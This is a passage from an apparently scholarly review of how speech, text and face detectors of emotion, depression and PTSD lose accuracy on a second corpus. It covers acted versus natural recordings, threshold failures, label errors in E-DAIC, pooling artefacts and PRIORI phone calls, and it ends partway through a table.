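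The largest losses are on eNTERFACE. Its six emotions are equally common in the test set, so the scores can be converted to the percentage of utterances that the detector labels correctly. The in-corpus score of 92.0 corresponds to 87% and the cross-corpus score of 54.4 to 24%, while guessing would give 17%. Much of the 87% may come from recognising sentences rather than emotions, because every eNTERFACE speaker says the same five sentences for a given emotion. The sentence is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label within one corpus without reflecting the person's state, and it disappears in any other corpus. Milner and colleagues think that this contributed to the high score. If so, some of the apparent loss reflects an in-corpus score that was too high.

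The table also gives little evidence that the gap between acted and natural speech explains most of the loss. A detector trained on one acted corpus does badly on the other. On eNTERFACE, the detector trained on YouTube videos even beats the one trained on RAVDESS, possibly because it had 13.7 hours of training speech rather than 0.9. On RAVDESS, the YouTube-trained detector does worse than the other two transferred detectors.

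### Calls to an emergency centre

Few cross-corpus tests use speech that would have taken place anyway. An exception is CEMO, a corpus of calls to a French medical emergency centre, which Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021), in *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared with the improvised scenes in IEMOCAP. The callers were patients, relatives or other people seeking help, and nothing about the recording was noticeable to them. The researchers tested one network design on 485 callers and IEMOCAP's ten actors, always keeping the test speakers out of the training data. For telling anger from neutral speech, the unweighted accuracy was:

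| Trained on | Tested on | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | IEMOCAP | 81.1% |
| CEMO | CEMO | 76.9% |
| IEMOCAP | CEMO | 61.9% |

Anger was not much harder to detect in real calls than in actors' speech, provided that the detector was trained on real calls. The in-corpus scores differ by 4.2 points. Training on actors' speech instead lowered the score on real calls by another 15 points, which cut the detector's advantage over guessing by more than half, from 26.9 points to 11.9.

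The 15-point loss may not be due to acting alone. The researchers caution that they can't tell how much of it comes from the different languages and tasks. Other differences between the corpora could also contribute. The calls have half IEMOCAP's sampling rate, and segments average 4.4 seconds in IEMOCAP and 1.7 in CEMO. "Anger" in CEMO includes annoyance and impatience, and IEMOCAP's ten speakers offer far less variety than CEMO's 485. Part of the loss could also come from a poorly set decision threshold, but that is hard to tell without an AUC.

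As in screening for depression, low prevalence would make most alarms false. Before the researchers excluded callers who never expressed an emotion, CEMO had 672 angry segments and about 5,500 neutral ones. If the transferred detector classified 61.9% of each correctly, only about one in six of its anger alarms would be correct. For the detector trained on CEMO, between one in four and one in three would be correct.

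With four emotions instead of two, unweighted accuracy was 63.0% within IEMOCAP and 45.6% within CEMO, compared with 25% for guessing. This gap is weaker evidence about the effect of acting than it seems, because the two sets of emotions differed. IEMOCAP's included sadness and happiness, while CEMO's included fear and a broad positive category covering relief, interest and amusement.

### Posed and spontaneous faces

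Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition*, tested eight commercial programs that name the emotion in a face. They used 937 videos from two collections, one of posed and one of spontaneous expressions, both covering the six emotions that Milner and colleagues used. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, and human observers did better. On posed expressions, the two best programs came close to the human level. On spontaneous ones, the programs were consistently less accurate, though still better than chance.

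Unlike in the speech studies, the researchers trained nothing. They bought finished detectors, as any customer would, and changed only the test videos. The result doesn't show how much better a detector trained on spontaneous faces would have done, so it can't separate the difficulty of such faces from a shortage of them in the training data. Different teams also filmed the two collections, so spontaneity is not the only difference between them.

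### Recent scores

Large losses still occur when the training and test corpora are both acted. Tiwari, Chakraborty and Kopparapu (2025), in *Emotion-Disentangled Embedding Alignment for Noise-Robust and Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained detectors on IEMOCAP and tested them on EMO-DB and RAVDESS combined. Their baseline feeds the 88 eGeMAPS features to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its F1 score for classifying arousal as high or low fell from 77.7% within IEMOCAP to 56.8% on the other corpora, and its score for valence fell from 66.7% to 54.1%. The researchers' new method of learning features reached 65.3% for arousal and 60.2% for valence on the other corpora.

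Differences in labelling probably account for some of this loss. The researchers labelled IEMOCAP by splitting raters' scores at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they labelled the test corpora by named emotion, so every angry or happy utterance counted as high arousal, however subdued it sounded. They also don't mention separating IEMOCAP's training and test data by speaker. If the same speakers appeared in both, the in-corpus scores are too high and the loss looks larger than it is.

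Speech embeddings from large pretrained models don't always transfer well either, and the results depend heavily on the model. *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025) compares seven of these models. The best was TRILLsson, which was trained to capture how something is said rather than which words are used. In one set of tests, TRILLsson scored between 46% and 72%, while five of the other six models scored below 45% in every one.

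The best-known current test on natural speech uses podcasts. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025) describes more than 400 hours of recordings gathered from audio-sharing websites over ten years. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on this material, described in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, and 93 teams took part. One task was to assign each segment to one of eight categories: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral.

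*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry classified 43.2% of the test segments correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.432. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) describes the previous year's test set as balanced across the eight categories. On a balanced set, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the winner did much better than chance. It combined 14 networks, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. Naini and colleagues also found that combining sound and text worked well.

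Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because listeners disagree about the emotions in podcast speech, and a detector can't reliably match a single label when the listeners who supplied it were split. About 20,000 of the training segments had no agreed emotion. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues kept these and trained on the full distribution of votes, so that a segment with two votes for happy and one for neutral counted as partly neutral. When they used a single label per segment instead, the macro-F1 of four of their networks fell by an average of 8% in relative terms.

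The challenge measures how hard natural speech is, but not how much worse a detector performs on a second corpus, because the training and test segments both come from MSP-Podcast. Podcasters also speak to an audience, so a detector that works on their voices may not work on a private phone call. Hume AI's *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026) moves closer to private talk. One of its tasks is to follow a conversation between two people and estimate the intensity of ten emotional qualities in one of them. Its scores won't be directly comparable with the accuracy on eight categories.

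### Does acted speech mislead?

A detector trained on acted speech could learn cues that are wrong for natural speech, or cues that are right but incomplete. If the cues are wrong, adding acted recordings to natural training data should reduce accuracy on natural speech. If they are only incomplete, adding the recordings should do no harm and might help.

The evidence mostly favours the second. The detector trained on IEMOCAP did better than chance on the emergency calls, despite the change of language. Milner and colleagues also trained a network on all four of their corpora, which raised the score on MOSEI from 52.8 to 55.0, and adversarial training raised it to 55.6. When they left out MOSEI and trained on the other three corpora, which were acted or elicited, the score was 48.1, about the same as guessing.

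Milner and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that acted speech helps with natural speech. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of acting. The combined training data included IEMOCAP as well as the two acted corpora, and combining them increased the total from 13.7 to 18.3 hours. Another 4.6 hours of YouTube speech might have helped as much or more.

Researchers can also elicit emotions from actors in different ways. *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors* argues that the main problem may be ad hoc elicitation rather than the use of actors. IEMOCAP gives some reason to think the method matters. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues note that its annotators reached agreement on 83.1% of improvised utterances but only 66.9% of scripted ones, from the same ten actors. Agreement makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that improvised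 anger sounds like anger in daily life.

The case against acted speech is stronger when researchers use it to test detectors. A score of 86% on actors would have badly misled a telephone company whose customers behaved like Huber and colleagues' volunteers. To examine how often researchers take this risk, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026), in *Unrequited Emotions*, read a sample of 88 papers on recognising emotion in speech and noted why the work was supposed to be useful and which corpora it used. IEMOCAP appeared in 41% of the papers and EMO-DB in 17%. About a third of the papers used only the six most popular corpora, four of which are acted.

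The stated purpose of the research had little influence on the choice of corpus. Wong and colleagues consider IEMOCAP best suited to entertainment, where the speech is also acted, but only 2 of the 16 papers that used only IEMOCAP mentioned entertainment. Sixteen papers, possibly including some of the same ones, gave healthcare as a motive, nearly always mental health. Three of the healthcare papers used only recordings the researchers had collected for the purpose, and two used a corpus of real and simulated stress. The other 11 tested their detectors on speech that was almost entirely acted.

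## Depression and trauma detectors tested on a second corpus

A depression detector can be almost perfect on its own corpus but useless on another. Ishikawa and Duke showed this in their 2026 audit. They rebuilt two published detectors from public code and ran them unchanged on other corpora, using the labels from those corpora only to score the results. They kept the usual cut-off, classifying a person as depressed if the estimated probability of depression was 0.5 or more.

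The first detector uses the Chinese transcripts of CMDC. A language model turns each question and its answer into an embedding, a logistic regression turns each embedding into a probability of depression, and the person's score is the average probability over all the questions. On new speakers from CMDC, the detector's F1 was about 0.95 and its AUC about 0.98. It was also tested on other corpora, including PDCH, which consists of Chinese clinical consultations with ratings on the Hamilton scale. The audit tried three cut-offs for depression on that scale.

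| CMDC detector tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH (Chinese), Hamilton 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, Hamilton 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, Hamilton 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

The second detector comes from the Italian interviews in ANDROIDS. One branch analyses the sound and another the words, and a weighted combination of the two gives the final score. Its in-corpus macro-F1 was 0.955. Each cell below gives its macro-F1 on another corpus, followed by the AUC:

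| ANDROIDS detector tested on | Sound | Words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 0.647 / 0.768 | 0.400 / 0.288 | 0.400 / 0.630 |
| E-DAIC | 0.250 / 0.518 | 0.243 / 0.553 | 0.238 / 0.524 |
| MODMA | 0.390 / 0.482 | 0.265 / 0.378 | 0.265 / 0.425 |
| PDCH | 0.472 / 0.625 | 0.424 / 0.468 | 0.503 / 0.520 |

### The same answer for everyone

The score of 0.238 on E-DAIC, which appears in both tables, is what a detector gets by calling everyone depressed. If it calls all 275 people depressed, it finds all 86 who are, so recall is 1 and precision is 86/275. The F1 for "depressed" is then 2 × 86 / (275 + 86) = 0.476. The detector never answers "not depressed", so the F1 for that class is 0, and the average of the two is 0.238. In general, a constant answer that is right for k of n people gives

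macro-F1 = k / (n + k)

Several other scores in the tables fit this formula. On MODMA, 0.265 is 13/49, the score for giving all 36 people the same label and being right for 13. The sound branch's higher score, 0.390, is 23/59, the score for giving all 36 the opposite label. On CMDC, 0.400 is 52/130, which fits a single label that is right for 52 of 78 people.

The CMDC detector's three PDCH scores, 9/71, 35/97 and 50/112, match those of a detector that calls all 62 people "not depressed", if 9, 35 and 50 of them fall below the three Hamilton cut-offs. The rise from 0.127 to 0.446 would then come entirely from raising the cut-off. This is an inference from summary scores, and other patterns of answers could occasionally produce the same numbers, but so many exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

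Other researchers have seen detectors fail in this way. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026), a network trained on E-DAIC was tested on five depressed and five healthy Mandarin speakers. It labelled all five depressed speakers and at least four of the healthy ones as depressed.

### Lost ranking or a misplaced cut-off?

If a detector gives everyone the same label, the only fault may be its cut-off, which could be moved. The AUC can show whether this is so, but it is imprecise when the test group is small. MODMA's scores suggest that it has 13 people in one class and 23 in the other. With groups of that size, a detector that guesses would have an AUC between about 0.30 and 0.70 in 19 out of 20 tests, and the CMDC detector's AUC of 0.672 is within that range. On E-DAIC, where the range for guessing is about 0.43 to 0.57, the same detector's AUC of 0.579 suggests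 that it kept a little of its ability to rank people. On PDCH, two of the three AUCs are below 0.5, so moving the cut-off would achieve little.

The clearest success is the sound branch trained on ANDROIDS and tested on CMDC. Its AUC of 0.768 is well above what guessing would normally produce on 78 people, even though the speakers changed from Italian to Chinese. The same branch failed on MODMA, which is also Chinese, so language can't explain the difference. Its AUC on E-DAIC was 0.518, close to chance, so the branch had not learned a sign of depression that works on every corpus.

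The branch that analyses words had an AUC of 0.288 on CMDC, which means that depressed people usually scored lower than the others. Ishikawa and Duke warn against reading this as a failure of text detectors in general, because the branch relies on a language model built for Italian. But the combined detector did worse on CMDC than sound alone, so a branch that works well on one corpus can make the whole detector worse on another.

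Misplaced cut-offs are also common in detectors that were never fitted to a depression corpus. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* compares ways of asking general-purpose language models to rate 189 DAIC interviews. In their typical configurations, two of the models had nearly the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80), but one flagged 24% of people and the other flagged 80%.

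### How reliable is the starting score?

A detector's loss on a second corpus is measured from its in-corpus score, which can be inflated or high by chance. For E-DAIC, Ishikawa and Duke recommend their subject-disjoint test of all 275 people over the official test on 56. They believe their macro-F1 of 0.723 is the highest reported under the same conditions, though many papers report higher scores on the official split.

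The audit also tested how well the official split can rank detectors. Ishikawa and Duke built 96 simple detectors that differed in their inputs, classifiers and ways of averaging over an interview. They ranked the detectors twice, by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set and by score on the test set itself. No detector was in the top three of both rankings. The top detector in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the top detector on the official test came 41st in cross-validation.

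Chance in who ends up in the test set is a large part of the problem. When the researchers resampled the 56 people with replacement 4,000 times, the official winner came first in only 32% of the samples. Some of the disagreement may come from a real shift, because the automatic interviewer conducted all the official test interviews but only some of the others. Either way, a gap of a few points on the official split is weak evidence of which detector is better. The losses in the audit's cross-corpus tests, mostly above 0.4, are too large to dismiss in this way.

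### Faces in a trial and in an interview

Sadeghi and colleagues compared tasks as well as corpora. In their German trial, they used a smartphone in a laboratory to film 251 participants with usable data, about half of whom had diagnosed depression. In the first phase, participants passively watched videos they had recorded of themselves, which alternated with words such as "hopeless" and "happy". They then read negative thoughts aloud to melancholic music. In the last two phases, three groups responded to negative and then positive statements, one in words, one by changing their facial expressions and one by doing both, while a control group matched geometric shapes.

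The researchers summarised each person's facial movements, gaze and head position in 882 numbers. They trained detectors on seven combinations of phase and group, and tested them on the 56 people in E-DAIC's official test set. They also trained detectors on E-DAIC and tested them on held-out people from the trial. The best detector for telling depressed people from the rest on E-DAIC was trained on the passive phase with all groups combined. It reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a detector trained on E-DAIC itself.

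Predictions of severity transferred poorly between the corpora. The best CCC was 0.21 from the trial to E-DAIC and 0.26 from E-DAIC to the trial, and many were close to 0. But CCCs within each corpus were also low, at 0.08 for E-DAIC and at most 0.28 for the trial in the matching comparison, so the change of corpus can't have lowered performance much.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on how similar the tasks are. Watching a screen resembles listening to an interviewer, they argue, so detectors trained on the passive phase should transfer best. The idea is plausible, but their results don't establish it:

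- When they trained on all the trial's participants and predicted severity in E-DAIC, the three passive combinations had CCCs of 0.03, 0.00 and 0.00. Three of the four active ones did better, at 0.10 to 0.15.
- The AUC of 0.70 fell to 0.57 when they trained the same passive combination on 80% of the participants. Losing a fifth of the training data should rarely matter that much, so chance probably played a part. With 17 of the 56 test participants labelled depressed, guessing gives an AUC of up to about 0.67 fairly often.
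- In the other direction, most of the test groups had 13 people or fewer. On 12 people, half of them depressed, guessing can produce anything from about 0.16 to 0.84. The passive phase with all groups combined had a larger test set, of roughly 50 people, and there the AUC was 0.57.

In the most striking of the small tests, the AUC was 1.00 but the macro-F1 was only 0.33 because the classification threshold failed. A perfect ranking would rarely occur by chance, but this one fits poorly with the argument about similar tasks. The participants were deliberately changing their facial expressions in response to positive statements, which is very unlike an ordinary interview. When the researchers used questionnaire scores instead of diagnoses as labels, the AUC fell to 0.78.

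Cut-offs were often misplaced on E-DAIC too. Five of the 28 classification tests on that corpus gave a macro-F1 of 0.23, the score a detector gets by labelling all 56 people as depressed.

### One storytelling task at two clinics

Most of these comparisons change the language, the task and the type of label together. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) kept all three nearly constant. German speakers at clinics in Aachen and Oldenburg sat in a quiet room and recorded one positive and one negative story from their lives on a tablet. Clinicians at both sites had diagnosed the patients by the same criteria. In an earlier study, the group's detector reached an AUC of 0.93 on 96 people in Aachen. A new detector, trained in Aachen and tested on 39 people in Oldenburg, reached 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.75.

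The new detector flagged 19 of the 20 patients in Oldenburg, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people. This looks like a threshold failure, but the AUC can't show whether it is one. The detector was a decision tree, and its AUC equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity, (0.95 + 0.32)/2 = 0.63. This happens when a detector in effect gives only two scores, one for yes and one for no, so there is no finer ranking to examine.

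One of the voice features shows how such false alarms could arise. Shimmer (unsteadiness in the strength of the voice) had these averages in the negative story, as a percentage of the average strength:

| | Healthy | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Aachen | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| Oldenburg | 16.9 | 14.7 |

High shimmer was associated with depression in Aachen, but the association was reversed in Oldenburg, which is a concept shift. A detector that learned the Aachen pattern would rate the healthy speakers in Oldenburg as more likely to be depressed than the patients there.

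Menne and colleagues blame recording conditions, including the tablets (an iPad in Aachen and a Samsung in Oldenburg) and the uncontrolled distance to the microphone. A fixed increase in everyone's shimmer from the new tablet can't be the whole explanation, because the patients' average was the same at both clinics. The Oldenburg participants were also more than ten years older on average, and the patients there had milder symptoms (an average Beck score of 16, compared with 26 in Aachen). The first of the coefficients that describe the broad shape of the sound spectrum also reversed direction between the clinics, although Menne and colleagues list such coefficients among their robust markers.

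Two comparisons suggest that speech added little in Oldenburg. A detector that used only a person's age, sex and years of education had an AUC of 0.67, slightly above the AUC for speech. The Beck questionnaire alone reached 0.82, and adding speech raised this to 0.83. However, the drop from 0.93 does not isolate the effect of changing clinics, because the earlier detector also used a different type of classifier and ten features instead of twenty.

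### Post-traumatic stress

Detectors of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have been tested less, but the best-known comparison shows the same pattern. For *Real-world PTSD Recognition*, Kathan, Bürger and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on 634 English YouTube videos. Half were interviews with people with PTSD about their experiences, and half were interviews with celebrities. They then tested the detectors on 20 German speakers, seven with PTSD, who read two stories aloud.

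The best AUC fell from 0.997 on held-out videos to 0.701 on the German recordings. These two numbers belong to different versions of the detector:

| Length of audio segments | YouTube interviews | German reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.956 | 0.701 |
| 30 seconds | 0.997 | 0.678 |

Both versions use a wav2vec 2.0 model that its developers had already adapted to recognise emotion. Versions built on other speech and audio models scored between 0.50 and 0.64 on the German recordings. With seven people in one group and 13 in the other, guessing gives an AUC between about 0.23 and 0.77 in 19 out of 20 tests. Even the best result is therefore compatible with no transfer, so Kathan and colleagues go too far in calling the detection "reliable".

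The 0.997 is also hard to interpret because a detector could separate the two groups without recognising PTSD. Celebrities are used to being interviewed and aren't usually describing a trauma. The videos may also differ in production quality, which *Is It PTSD or the Production?* (2026) investigates. None of these cues would be available when everyone reads the same stories.

In both corpora, speakers with PTSD were quieter and varied their pitch less. The differences in average pitch and in the number of loudness peaks per second reversed between the corpora. Kathan and colleagues suggest that differences between English and German explain some of these reversals, but the change from interviews to reading could also explain them.

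### Pooling corpora can hide the loss

When corpora are small, researchers sometimes combine several and test on new speakers from the combined set. A detector can then appear to work across corpora when it has only learned to tell them apart. Suppose that corpora A and B each have 100 people, 50 of them depressed in A and 10 in B. A program that gives everyone in A the same score and everyone in B a lower one has an AUC of 0.74, because a random depressed person probably comes from A and a random healthy one probably comes from B.

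Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, derived a general formula for the AUC of a program that knows only which corpus a person comes from and how common depression is in each corpus. The AUC is 0.697 for five corpora with 590 speakers of English, Italian and Mandarin. The share of speakers with depression ranges from 11% to 52% across these corpora.

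Real detectors can use this shortcut. Polak and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which corpus a speaker came from, using eGeMAPS features or speech embeddings, and the classifiers were right for at least 97.5% of speakers. Depression detectors built on the same inputs had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73 on new speakers from the combined set. When the researchers left out a whole corpus and tested on it, the AUCs were 0.43 to 0.48, no better than guessing. The embedding with the highest AUC on the combined set (0.725) had the lowest on left-out corpora (0.434).

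To test whether unequal shares of depressed people caused the gap between the two kinds of test, Polak and colleagues removed participants until 19% of those in each corpus were depressed. The gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.023 for one embedding and from 0.113 to slightly below zero for eGeMAPS. Removing a similar number of people without changing the shares made almost no difference. The confidence intervals are wide, and the two kinds of test weighted the training data differently, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the shortcut. But testing on new speakers is not enough when every corpus is in both the training and the test data.

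### When the labels don't match

Label mismatch is the concept shift that occurs when two corpora define depression differently. The Hamilton cut-offs in PDCH are an extreme case, since the same answers can apparently score 0.127 or 0.446 depending on the cut-offs.

How each corpus defines "not depressed" matters as much. In *Context Matters*, Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on the faces of mothers trying to resolve a disagreement with their child, and another on the faces of patients in clinical interviews. When they tested each detector in the other setting, transfer was "modest at best", which they take as a sign that depression may look different in different contexts. But the non-depressed mothers had never been treated for depression, while the patients had all initially been diagnosed with it and counted as "not depressed" once their Hamilton score fell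 below 15. The first detector therefore learned to separate depressed mothers from mothers never treated for depression, while the second learned to separate ill patients from improved ones. Weak transfer between these tasks would be unsurprising even if depression looked the same in both settings.

Making the labels match doesn't always help. Sadeghi and colleagues repeated their tests with PHQ-8 labels in both corpora instead of diagnoses in one and PHQ-8 scores in the other. For detectors trained on the whole trial and tested on E-DAIC, the average AUC over the seven combinations was 0.62 with mismatched labels and 0.64 with matched ones. With 56 test participants, the comparison could easily miss a small benefit. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* argues that the choice of questionnaire does affect transfer. Its model was trained on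 recordings of pregnant women in the United States, who filled in both the PHQ-8 and a version of a questionnaire designed for use around childbirth, and was then applied to two general psychiatric corpora.

Labels can disagree even within one corpus. Some papers count 86 depressed people in E-DAIC and others count 66, although both groups say they use a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. The participant table of Sadeghi and colleagues, who count 66, shows where the difference comes from:

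| PHQ-8 score | Labelled not depressed | Labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 189 | 0 |
| 10 to 14 | 18 | 25 |
| 15 to 19 | 2 | 31 |
| 20 to 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 209 | 66 |

The extra 20 people all have scores of 10 or more but are labelled "not depressed". *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024) identifies them by participant number and treats the labels as errors in the corpus files. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) lists the same 20 numbers. It also gives the totals as 189 depressed and 86 not depressed, but its own counts by severity show that the two totals are swapped. Not every copy of the labels has all the errors, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* found only six mismatches in the files it used.

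The discrepancy is large enough to distort comparisons. A detector that perfectly identified who had a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more would have a macro-F1 of 0.91 instead of 1 against the uncorrected labels. A detector that classified everyone as depressed would score 0.194 instead of 0.238. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the label from the PHQ-8 score.

### How often researchers test on a second corpus

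In 2015, Mitra and colleagues noted that most work on depression and speech used one corpus at a time. When they trained models on German speech and tested them on hospital conversations, some models' scores tracked whether a recording came from a patient's admission or discharge. They also found that the best features and models differed between read and spontaneous speech.

Testing on a second corpus is still uncommon, although reviews disagree about how uncommon:

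| Review | Tested on independent data |
|---|---|
| *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* | 2 of 68 studies (3%) |
| Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* | 12 of 37 evaluations (32%) |

The second figure is probably higher because of the studies the review admitted. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues required at least 50 participants, labels from a clinician and a subject-disjoint test, and they excluded 32 evaluations that had the same speakers in the training and test data. Better-designed studies may also be more likely to include a second corpus. The definition of independent data allowed no overlap in participants, place or period of collection. In the first review, 60 of the 68 studies used only cross-validation or repeated splits within one collection.

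Average scores in the literature are a poor guide to how detectors perform on other data. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled 43 studies of spoken or written language and found an average accuracy of 80%. According to Ishikawa and Duke, 73 of the 131 performance estimates in the published version of that review come from DAIC or a corpus derived from it. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* concludes that text detectors screen about as well as standard questionnaires, but reports that detectors combining text and speech became clearly less accurate on external data.

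Tests in real clinical or community settings are even rarer. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found three among their 37 evaluations. They also counted three that used recordings from outside a laboratory or consulting room. Two of these used telephone interviews, and one used WhatsApp voice messages from participants' own phones.

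## The same people recorded in more than one setting

A cross-corpus test changes the speakers along with the setting, as the comparison of Aachen and Oldenburg did. Recording the same people in two settings avoids this. Each person has the same voice, accent and diagnosis in both, so a gap in performance can't come from differences between two groups of speakers. If the device and the rating scale also stay the same, the main remaining differences are in the setting itself, such as who the person is talking to, about what, and why.

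One weakness usually remains. The label has to come from somewhere, and it often comes from one of the two settings being compared.

### Clinical and personal calls on one phone

The most informative recordings of this kind come from PRIORI, a University of Michigan project on bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of depression and of mania or its milder form, hypomania. Fifty-one people with the disorder and nine without it used a study smartphone as their main phone for six to twelve months. An app recorded their side of every call, producing nearly 53,000 recordings and more than 4,000 hours of audio. Each week, a clinician spoke to each participant and rated the past week's depression on the Hamilton scale and mania on a similar scale.

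Matton, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Into the Wild*, compared these clinical calls with the personal ones. They kept only participants with bipolar disorder, calls from a single phone model, and ratings that showed either clear depression or almost no symptoms. They gave each personal call the label of the clinical call on the same day, and counted all of a person's personal calls that day as one observation. This left 286 clinical calls and 215 days of personal calls.

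Speech recognition software transcribed the calls. From the transcripts and their timing, the researchers computed 217 features, such as call length, pauses, parts of speech and the share of words that express emotion. They added the frequencies of 20,738 words and word pairs, then used a linear regression to predict the Hamilton score. They tested the model on 12 people, one at a time, after training it on the others. For each person, they calculated the correlation between predicted and rated depression, then averaged the results. This average measures how well the model tracks changes in a person's depression, not how well it tells depressed people from healthy ones.

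The average correlation was 0.64 in clinical calls and 0.32 in personal calls. Matton and colleagues then removed two groups of features, those that depend on the length of the call and the word frequencies:

| Features | Clinical calls | Personal calls |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Without call length | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Without word frequencies | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Without either | 0.31 | 0.33 |

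Removing both groups eliminates the clinical calls' entire advantage. Removing only one reduces it much less, probably because each group can partly substitute for the other. The personal calls lose nothing in either case.

### How an interview creates its own signal

In a Hamilton interview, the clinician might ask, "Have you had difficulty falling asleep?" Someone who sleeps well says no and the clinician moves on, while someone who doesn't will probably describe the problem. Matton and colleagues inspected the calls and found that clinicians also tended to ask people with severe symptoms more follow-up questions. Each symptom therefore tends to add some speech, which makes the length of the call a rough count of symptoms. The detector's input doesn't include the clinician's speech, but the follow-up questions still lengthen the recording and increase the number of separate stretches of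 speech.

Call length correlated with rated depression at 0.42 in clinical calls and 0.11 in personal ones. A model that used only timing features reached 0.63 in clinical calls, almost as high as a model using all the features. In personal calls, timing features alone gave no usable model.

Another analysis of PRIORI's clinical calls included the clinician's side. *Identifying Mood Episodes Using Dialogue Features from Clinical Interviews* reports that when patients were depressed, calls lasted about 35 seconds longer, and clinicians paused for longer within their turns but spoke for slightly less time. Call length predicted mood so well that the researchers left it out of their detectors to study finer patterns. The remaining turn-taking features had an AUC of at most 0.63 for depression, compared with 0.74 for the rhythm of the patient's speech and 0.76 for the two combined. Most of the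 information about mood in turn-taking may therefore come from call length.

Word choice works in a similar way. In the model that Matton and colleagues built from word frequencies alone, "yes" and "really bad" raised the predicted severity, and "normal", "good" and "nope" lowered it. These are answers to the rating scale's questions, but in a call to a friend, "yes" could answer any question. The model had a correlation of 0.46 in clinical calls and −0.02 in personal ones, where the researchers had to loosen their selection rule to get a model.

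Unlike background noise, these cues reflect the person's state, since someone who says yes to a question about guilt probably feels guilty. But their meaning depends on the question, so the same cue can indicate a different state in another conversation, which is a concept shift.

### What carried over

Leaving aside the word frequencies, 21 features had a significant correlation with depression in clinical calls and 11 in personal calls. Only two were on both lists:

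| Feature | Clinical calls | Personal calls |
|---|---|---|
| Words of negative emotion | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Words of anxiety | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Both correlations were higher in personal calls, and the one for anger words rose from 0.04 to 0.31. Matton and colleagues suggest that people show their emotions more openly to friends and family than to a clinician. The software often transcribed crying as laughter or noise, which the researchers discovered by listening to the recordings after laughter appeared to increase with depression in personal calls.

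The count of two probably understates the overlap. Because the researchers tested 217 features, they set a strict threshold, and with 215 observations a correlation had to reach about 0.25 to pass. The use of nouns (0.46 in clinical calls and 0.23 in personal ones) and of words of agreement such as "yes" (0.29 and 0.23) narrowly missed it in personal calls. Agreement may therefore also be related to mood outside the interview, though less strongly.

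### Is the gap due to the setting?

The clinician based the Hamilton score on the same answers that the detector analysed. A detector that recovered those answers would match the score even if the patient had described the week inaccurately. The label for the personal calls also came from the clinician's call, so the personal calls would probably have produced a lower correlation even if depression sounded identical in both settings. A questionnaire completed separately from both kinds of call would be a fairer label.

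Transcription errors may also have contributed. On a hand-transcribed sample of PRIORI, the transcription software had a word error rate of 39.7%, or about four errors for every ten words spoken. If it made more errors in personal calls, which can take place anywhere, those errors would have weakened the word features there.

The main gap is less likely to be due to chance. The correlations for the 12 people had a standard deviation of 0.12 in clinical calls and 0.25 in personal calls, so a difference of 0.32 between the averages is large. The match between 0.31 and 0.33 after removing both feature groups is less certain, because each average could easily be off by 0.1. Similar accuracy also does not mean that the two models relied on the same cues.

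Matton and colleagues trained a separate model for each setting, which is the most important limitation for distribution shift. The figure of 0.32 comes from a detector trained on personal calls. It indicates how much information about depression such calls contain, not how a detector trained on clinical recordings would perform on them.

### Training on clinical calls and testing on personal ones

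An earlier pilot with six of the project's patients did include that test. Karam, Mower Provost and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologically Valid Long-Term Mood Monitoring of Individuals with Bipolar Disorder Using Speech*, trained detectors on clinical calls and applied them to personal calls made on the same day by a person who was not in the training data. They also trained detectors on the personal calls themselves. To protect privacy, the detectors used only statistics of the sound, such as average pitch over several seconds, and no words. The average AUCs for telling each state from a normal mood were:

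| | Trained and tested on clinical calls | Trained on clinical, tested on personal | Trained and tested on personal calls |
|---|---|---|---|
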